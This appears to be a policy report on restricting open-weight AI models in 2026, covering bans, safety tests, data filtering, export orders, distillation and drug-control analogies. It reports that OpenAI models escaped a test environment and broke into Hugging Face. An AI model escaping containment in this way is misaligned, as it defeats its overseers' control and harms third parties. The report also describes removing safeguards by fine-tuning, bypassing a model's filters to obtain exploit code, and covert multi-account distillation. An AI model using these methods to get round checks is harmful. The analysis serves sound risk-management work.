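Most users don't need to do the fine-tuning themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm is already happening on a large scale, whereas the evidence on weapons comes mostly from tests. For example, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, but the test did not show that a beginner could have made anything with the answer.

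Closed models can lose their safeguards too. Gomes cites an experiment that used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can monitor or close that service. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open weights can also put closed models at risk, because attackers can study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share.

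### Banning the use of Chinese models

Kimi K3 started a political fight in Washington over models that developers publish on purpose. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models (Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*). But those scores may be a poor guide to its danger. British and American government testers found it significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

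American officials had already considered several ways to restrict Chinese models the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four:

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a license.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese AI companies.
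- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply-chain security against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban.

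Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open-weight competitors.

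Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in late July in a post Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, but argued that barring American businesses from using them would not address the danger, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

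Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain from two of these proposals, which would slow its Chinese competitors. As Amodei acknowledged, it would also gain from a ban on using Chinese models, so his argument against such a ban is more credible. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense could take years.

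Amodei's argument is strong against a ban meant to prevent misuse. Airbnb, which uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, would obey the ban, but a criminal group running the same model on its own computers would not. A use ban makes more sense as protection against hidden backdoors in Chinese models, another risk that people in Washington have raised. A business that stops using a compromised model becomes safer whether or not criminals obey.

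The US government has not imposed a general ban so far. The administration's August framework for testing new models says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government had put no developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

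In November, officials were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it has the same weakness as a ban, because people planning an attack won't comply.

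### Restricting models that fail safety tests

A narrower option is to ban only models that fail a safety test, whatever country they come from. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that models should be tested even though their safeguards are easy to remove. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. Ordinary companies and users would find a banned model unattractive, much like other goods on the dark web.

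MacCarthy also argues that bad actors would have trouble getting a banned model. He says they would need to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a commercial cloud, and US law can reach both. But people downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights over BitTorrent, without any such platform. The argument is stronger for running very large models, which few people can do at home, but a user could still rent chips from a company outside US jurisdiction. MacCarthy accepts that this is the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China to solve it.

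Testing an open-weight model before release could do much more than banning it afterwards, but only if the testers first try to remove its safeguards, as a misuser would. Zhang describes how OpenAI assessed its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models on the test came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. But other companies' open models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so users who couldn't get it had substitutes.

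Regulators would have to decide how much those substitutes matter. If they consider only how much danger a new model adds, a developer can point to the last model released, and the permitted level of danger can rise a little each time. If they set a fixed limit, they may ban a model even though equally dangerous ones can already be downloaded. The tests are also one-sided. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

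### Do restrictions push users out of sight?

Gomes argues the opposite, that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may not reduce risk, because users would move to less visible channels such as unapproved tools, foreign providers and illegal supply chains.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. He also notes that Hugging Face has grown to more than two million public models, which shows how hard enforcement would be but not what users do after a ban. His most relevant evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

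The 69 percent figure counts organizations, not people, and it includes organizations that only suspected prohibited use. If a ban cut the number of employees using a tool at one company from 1,000 to 50, the company would still be among the 69 percent, though use had fallen by 95 percent. The survey also concerns workplace rules against public AI services, which an employee can break by opening a website. It doesn't measure how many people would go to the trouble of finding and running a banned model.

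Some displacement seems very likely, given what happened with pirate sites and chips. It's less clear how much a government would lose sight of who uses a model and how. Developers already can't monitor what people do with downloaded weights, although hosting sites can count downloads and cloud companies know who their customers are. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. If a ban drove those users to BitTorrent, Hugging Face could no longer count their downloads, but the model would also be less convenient for nearly all of them. Gomes's point about alternatives is sensible either way, because people have less reason to seek out a banned model if they can get a safer one that meets their needs.

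### Free speech

American law may limit what the government can do before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The nearest precedents come from encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code, though researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

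Courts are especially wary of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. If courts applied the same rules to weights, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous before it could stop the release. A developer could then publish a model whose dangers testing had missed. Laws against using a model for a cyberattack raise fewer of these problems because they punish what someone does, but they apply only after a person has the model.

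### Filtering the training data

Developers may be able to avoid some of these problems by publishing models that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, while for the others the team removed documents that might provide knowledge useful for biological weapons.

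The researchers first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. This caught 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.4 percent of those in a smaller final stage. The strongest filter deleted every flagged document. A more selective version used a small AI model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and deleted only 5 percent of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

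The filtered models did poorly on a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of training on 300 million tokens of text. Earlier protections, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within several hundred rounds.

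This is the best result so far for protecting an open-weight model, but the attack used little compute. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model this small on 300 million tokens would take one H100 chip roughly nine hours. Collecting that much relevant text may be harder than paying for the chip. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attackers with small budgets, but weak evidence about a government or a well-funded group. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

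The protection also failed when the attackers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the model could use material it had not learned in training. Adding "circuit breaking", a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this attack. None of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt.

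It is also uncertain whether the method works for leading models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the weapons-related multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

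Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one side's skills might remove the other's. Filtering can also have side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites research in which models that had seen less undesirable material were harder to train to refuse requests about it.

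The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available but warns developers not to rely on it alone. Researchers don't yet know which training documents produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure it has removed enough. A user who wants the missing knowledge can also switch to an unfiltered model, as some OxyContin users switched to heroin.

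### Removable parts and resistance to retraining

Filtering has another drawback for developers, because a model that never learned advanced virology can't help virologists either. A developer could instead put the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public version.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The developer adds new experts to a trained model. Only the new experts learn from hazardous training text. The developer switches them off for ordinary text, so the original experts learn to work without them and gradually lose their hazardous knowledge. The developer deletes the new experts before release.

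*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise describes a method meant to let a developer control who can use a model's riskier abilities. It does not settle how well such methods withstand determined attackers. Amodei also mentioned joint work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop someone from teaching it to the model again. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tackles this by preparing a model before release to resist learning a forbidden subject. The method succeeds if the model still does badly on that subject after an attacker fine-tunes it, but remains useful for everything else. This goal is more ambitious than filtering because the model must also resist acquiring the missing knowledge, even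 through attacks its developer didn't anticipate before release.

Modular training creates its own security risk. If a developer keeps the removed experts for approved laboratories, it has a compact file that holds much of the model's most dangerous knowledge. Anyone who stole that file could add it back to the public version.

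## Stopping new releases: the June 2026 order, distillation and China's open models

Safer training protects the public only from models whose developers choose to use it. A government can also try to keep a dangerous model away from people altogether. The United States has tried this with closed models. Whether this makes a capability scarce depends on how soon another developer can offer it.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

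The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mostly covered chips, but it also limited exports of model weights. Companies would have needed a license to send the weights of some closed models to any other country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 30,000 of them would take about three months to reach that threshold. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total.

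The rule exempted published weights, just as US export rules exempt published software in general, partly to protect free speech. A developer who needed a license to send weights to one foreign customer could therefore have posted them online for everyone without a license, which looks backwards if the aim is to keep a capability scarce.

Companies had 120 days to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). That period ended in mid-May 2025, the same month BIS abandoned the rule, so nobody learned whether limits on exporting weights would work.

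### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing security flaws.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). It was the first time the United States had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

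The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

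The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks described this as making a cyberweapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order did not make that ability scarcer. Officials may have worried more about what else people could get Fable to do, since its underlying model was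 much better at hacking than its rivals.

The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again after the Commerce Department considered the risk of diversion, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable returned the next day.

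Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The order also hurt security, because organizations using Mythos 5 to repair software also lost access to it for two weeks. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

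### Is using a model an export?

People who use a closed model send prompts and get answers, but never receive a copy of the model. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers answering a prompt. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as an export. Rozenshtein finds the order's legal basis at least plausible, because a model's answers could themselves be controlled information, such as what someone needs to develop a cyberweapon.

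An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend in court but much less useful. Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so the order would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the safeguards, rather than ordinary users. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate.

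### GLM-5.2 and the evidence for displacement

On June 13, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers of its programming service. It published the weights on June 16 (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). In an apparent reference to the order, Z.ai said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (Fortune 2026).

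In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that this was no coincidence. They also count an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a Japanese model marketed as free from export controls as responses to the order. In at least some of these cases, the marketing clearly was a response. But training a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes a long time, so Z.ai must have been close to releasing it anyway.

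Usage data are better evidence than release dates. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) collected daily traffic from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among hundreds of models. The table shows how many prompt tokens users sent to Z.ai's models.

| June 2026 | GLM-5.1 (billions a day) | GLM-5.2 (billions a day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 (average) | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| 13 (Saturday) | 42 | 0 | 42 |
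| 14 (Sunday) | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 15 (Monday) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 16 (Tuesday) | 232 | 30 | 262 |
| 17 (Wednesday) | 346 | 255 | 600 |
| 22–30 (approximate average) | 30 | 300 | 330 |

The launch of GLM-5.2 explains the jump in GLM-5.1's traffic better than the order does. The jump came on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model more widely. If people who had lost Fable were turning to whatever Z.ai offered, GLM-5.1 should have gained users from June 13, but its traffic fell over the weekend and was still below average on Monday. It's unclear why the older model gained so much traffic on Tuesday, though software may have sent requests for GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.1 while the new model was still being set up.

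Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of June 9 to 17.6 percent in the week of June 23. Its weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, while GLM's grew by about 1.9 trillion, so most of GLM's growth must have come from elsewhere. OpenAI's traffic grew by roughly 0.6 trillion, so the users Anthropic lost could have gone there instead. These figures therefore don't support the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that GLM took most of Anthropic's loss. Anthropic probably lost more than 0.3 trillion tokens of traffic to the order, because Fable would presumably have kept growing. But Fable had been out for only three days, and many of its users could return to Anthropic's older models.

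American companies were also moving to Chinese models well before June. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled more than 30 percent of US companies' traffic in every week from February 8, compared with 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 (Quartz (2026)). An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American ones. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so these shares are probably much higher than in the market as a whole. Payment records from the finance company Ramp, which cover a wider range of businesses, show a smaller change. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share that paid for services running open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July (Fortune (2026)).

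The order may have had a slower effect on trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that the order made potential customers, especially in Europe, wary of relying on American models for anything essential. Chen and Soni found start-ups switching to Chinese models much faster than large corporations, and an analyst they interviewed expected developers to use Chinese models for some tasks rather than replace American ones completely. No data yet show how much of this switching is due to lost trust and how much to lower prices.

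### How good a substitute GLM-5.2 was

For many kinds of work, GLM-5.2 was a decent replacement. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

| Measure | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web development, Code Arena (Elo rating) | 1,654 | 1,593 |
| Long office tasks, AA-Briefcase (Elo rating) | 1,587 | 1,266 |
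| Fine-tuning other models, PostTrainBench | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Average cost of an AA-Briefcase task | $31 | $2.40 |

An Elo rating predicts how often one competitor will beat another. On the usual scale, judges would prefer Fable's web pages to GLM-5.2's about 59 percent of the time and its office work about 86 percent of the time. A company might accept GLM-5.2's weaker results for a thirteenth of the price. It didn't need its own data center to run the model, because nine companies were offering it through OpenRouter the day after Z.ai published the weights, and an order against any one of them would have left eight others.

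Substitutes for ordinary programming were plentiful during the order, but the hacking capability the government had most reason to fear stayed scarce. Security researchers found that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same software flaws as Mythos, though Kahn points out that several other public models could too. Mythos was unusual because it could combine flaws into a working attack on its own, and there was no sign that GLM-5.2 could do this. A narrower order might have kept Mythos away from attackers without taking Fable from everyone else, although Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos.

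Restrictions can also push cybersecurity defenders toward Chinese models. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions within hours. This is one case, but it is more direct evidence of displacement than anything in the June traffic data.

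### Copying a capability by distillation

Distillation, which needs only a model's answers and not its weights, usually works like this:

1. The developer gets access to the stronger model, or "teacher", sometimes through many accounts so that no single one attracts attention.
2. It sends the teacher a huge number of prompts on the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
3. It saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. For code, it can do this automatically by running each program.
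4. It trains its own model, the "student", to give the saved answers to the same prompts.

In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. A common measure of the student's error is

error = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10 percent, the error for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 50 percent, the error falls to 0.7. Repeating this over billions of tokens teaches the student to approach problems the way the teacher does.

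A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model. But distillation still requires a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the student model may do badly on tasks that the prompts didn't cover.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale, covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. American officials made further accusations in September. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models, so the dispute is about taking answers from a competitor without permission.

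It's hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. OpenAI would benefit from a crackdown on distillation, which makes Ball's doubts more credible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thinks people overstate its effect and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Neither estimated the size of the effect. A good estimate would require training the same model with and without the teacher model's answers, and outsiders can't do that with Moonshot's data.

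Distillation gives governments a better reason to limit access to a closed model. The Commerce Department could argue that letting people query a model is close to handing it over, since they can use the answers to build a rival. *Harvard Law Review* questions this argument, because under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

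The timing of a restriction also matters. GLM-5.2 came out four days after Fable 5, so it could have learned little or nothing from it. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 private for longer, developers who rely on distillation would have had to keep distilling older models. That could slow them down, but only if other companies with equally good models kept theirs private too.

### The gap between open and closed models

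The value of holding back a closed model depends on how far behind the open ones are. Researchers can measure the gap as a delay:

gap = date an open model reaches a given score − date a closed model first reached it

NTIA called this period the policymaking runway. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber skills. According to Uren, the institute compared Chinese open models released in mid-April with closed models that included Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

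If that delay also applied to Mythos 5, an open model would match its hacking skills between October 2026 and January 2027. The June order lasted less than three weeks, so even a perfectly enforced version would have covered only a small part of that delay. A developer can make better use of the delay by giving trusted partners early access, because the partners can repair software before most attackers have an equally capable model.

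Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap soon after the institute's report. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July, and it ranked third on one index of general ability, second on another and first on a test of web programming. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. K3 did worse in government hacking tests, so these rankings exaggerate how close it was on the skills that worry governments most. A single figure for the gap can overstate or understate it for a particular skill.

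The gap is also longer if the comparison includes unreleased models. One of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was more capable than anything the company was selling at the time. Released models are the right comparison for misuse by the public, but unreleased ones matter more for theft, since a thief who took their weights could skip the whole delay.

### Whether China will keep publishing

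Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so the Chinese government has more power over the gap than the American government does. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from some models, according to Forkast. Moonshot still went ahead with Kimi K3 later that month.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided whether to. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to keep models open. But he also called for security and control, and warned about losing control of AI. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict.

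Publishing model weights has benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world, which helps young companies attract investors and staff. A developer short of chips can also let foreign users run the model on their own hardware. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the Chinese companies' approach of giving away the weights and selling the services around them to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. Z.ai's head of product told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the company had to be open to get people to use its models.

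Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead China to stop releasing open models. The government already watches the domestic internet closely, and running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely trigger. Uren expects restrictions fairly soon, because leaders who care so much about control are unlikely to tolerate increasingly powerful models with removable safeguards. Both views are informed guesses, and Chinese developers had shown no clear sign of publishing less by mid-August.

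Like the Taliban's opium bans, a Chinese ban on releasing open models would cut new supply but leave existing stocks in use. Open models would then improve more slowly unless developers elsewhere replaced the Chinese ones. US restrictions on American open models would have a weaker effect. Just Security argues that they wouldn't slow China and would push universities, start-ups and governments toward Chinese models. That seems likely as long as Chinese developers keep publishing the best open models.

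### Where export controls could work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks even though developers can't control published weights, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints.

The June order is a useful test of that condition. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the company was not a chokepoint for the skills in the Amazon report, because users could get them from many other models. It may have been a chokepoint for a few months for the more advanced hacking that Mythos 5 could do. Before issuing an order, officials would need to test the available substitutes as well as the model itself to find out which situation they faced.

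The supply chain for open models is narrowest just before a developer publishes the weights, because only a few companies can build a leading model and they hold every copy until then. But the companies with the strongest open models are in China, where an American license requirement can't stop them from publishing. The United States can make their work harder by limiting their access to chips, and American developers can try to block distillation, but stopping a release outright would take a decision by the Chinese government.

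## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Decades of pressure on cocaine dealers barely affected the drug's price, but action against a few chemical suppliers made methamphetamine scarce within months. The table compares the main drug cases with the attempts to restrict pirated files and AI.

| Case | Target | Effect on price or access | Duration | Displacement or substitution |
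|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cocaine enforcement, 1985–2005 | Dealers, shipments, coca | Price fell by three quarters; enforcement may have kept it 5–15% higher than otherwise | Occasional shortages, one of 18 months | New dealers; coca moved within the Andes |
| Taliban poppy ban, 2022 | Farmers | Opium output down 95%; pure heroin nearly doubled in price abroad | Over four years, weaker in 2026 | Some growing moved to Pakistan and Myanmar |
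| Australian heroin shortage, 2001 | Probably importers, after poor harvests | Overdose deaths down 59% in a year | Worst for months; incomplete recovery by 2003 | Cocaine and methamphetamine |
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Chemical suppliers | Price tripled; purity fell from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, up to 18 for health | Other precursors, then Mexican supply |
| OxyContin reformulation, 2010 | A crushable pill | Misuse down about 40% | Lasting | Heroin |
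| Fentanyl shortage, 2023 | Possibly Chinese precursors | Purity fell from 25% to 11%; deaths down by over a third | About three years so far | None clear yet |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Online drug markets | Sales fell for nine weeks | One or two months | Surviving markets |
| UK piracy blocks, 2012–14 | 1, 19, then 53 sites | Last round raised legal streaming visits by 7–12% | Measured over a few months | Other pirate sites, VPNs |
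| Chip export controls, since 2022 | Nvidia chips bound for China | B300 servers now cost 5–6 times the US price | Steep price rise only in 2026 | Smuggling, rentals, Chinese chips |
| LLaMA takedowns, 2023 | Copies on hosting sites | Model stayed available | No clear effect | BitTorrent |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, 2026 | Access to two closed models | Everyone lost access at first | Under three weeks | Probably other models |

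Shortages lasted longest when a few importers or chemical companies supplied the trade, or when a government controlled the land where farmers grew the crop. Closing websites had the shortest effects. But the table makes supply control look more successful than it normally is, because researchers study sudden shortages for being unusual.

Substitution can also be temporary. After heroin became scarce in New South Wales, police incidents for cocaine possession or use rose by as much as 207 percent, then returned to their earlier level after about six months, according to *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users*. A switch to another AI model in the first weeks of a ban may likewise be a poor predictor of what users will do a year later.

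### Which drug case fits which AI control

Limits on chip exports most resemble the 1995 action against methamphetamine precursors, since both target an input that few companies make. But chips last for years, so cutting off new ones slows a developer's growth without taking away those it already has.

A Chinese ban on publishing weights would be closest to the Taliban's ban on poppy, because in both cases the government has power over the producers. But downloaded weights don't get used up the way traders' stocks of opium do.

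Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release is like making OxyContin hard to crush. It will reduce misuse only if people have no equally capable substitute.

Takedowns of published weights are closest to blocking pirate sites. They are likely to affect mainly people who want the easiest option.

Withholding a new closed model is like keeping a new drug from spreading while it has few suppliers, which is when Caulkins and Reuter expect enforcement to work best. The comparison holds only if no other developer is about to offer the same ability.

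### Copies and doses

If police seize 90 percent of a drug, they remove 90 percent of the doses, but if a government deletes 90 percent of the copies of a model, anyone who can find one of the remaining copies can still use it.

Suppose there are 50 copies, and the government has a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the rest. Then:

chance that every copy disappears = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent

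On average, five of the 50 copies would survive, and their owners could make more. To have an even chance of deleting all 50, the government would need a 98.6 percent chance of deleting each one.

The chance of removing every copy depends heavily on whether the copies are removed independently of one another. If two hosting companies held all 50 copies and each had a 90 percent chance of obeying a removal order, the chance of removing everything would be 81 percent. After one notice, GitHub removed every version of the LLaMA download tool that the notice named, but this removed none of the BitTorrent copies.

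The same arithmetic makes it risky to share weights before publication. If a developer gives them to 40 outside groups, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is one in three. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model both leaked this way.

Even when copies of a large model are plentiful, chips are still scarce, which can limit how many people use it at once. This scarcity does much less to stop a single attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the cost of one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open.

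### Total harm and a single catastrophe

A control that halves heroin use does a lot of good even though half the use continues. A partly effective control would also reduce some harms from AI. If fewer people use image models to make child sexual abuse material, there will be less of it.

A biological attack differs from a drug sale because one success could kill a great many people. If 200 people would like to carry out an attack with a model's help and a control deters 95 percent of them, ten remain, and the reduction in risk depends on who those ten are.

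| Each attacker's chance of success | Chance of at least one success, 200 attackers | Chance of at least one success, 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 87% | 10% |
| 10% for the ten who remain, 0.1% for the other 190 | 71% | 65% |

The control prevents most of the danger in the first row but very little in the second, because the people it deters there would almost certainly have failed anyway. Takedowns are probably closer to the second row, since a skilled and determined person is more likely to find another copy.

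A control can also make the attack harder for the attackers who remain. Restricting the physical materials for a weapon could do this even after everyone has the model. If a control halved each attacker's chance of success for the ten capable attackers in the second row, the chance of at least one success would fall to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they show why a fall in the number of users can be a poor measure of safety.

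### How weights age

Downloaded weights don't run out, but better models overtake them. Researchers disagree about how long that takes. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. If so, the longer estimate is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar problems.

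AISI estimated the gap in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 fell further behind on long simulated attacks than on short, specific tasks, though it had results from fewer long tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two organizations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

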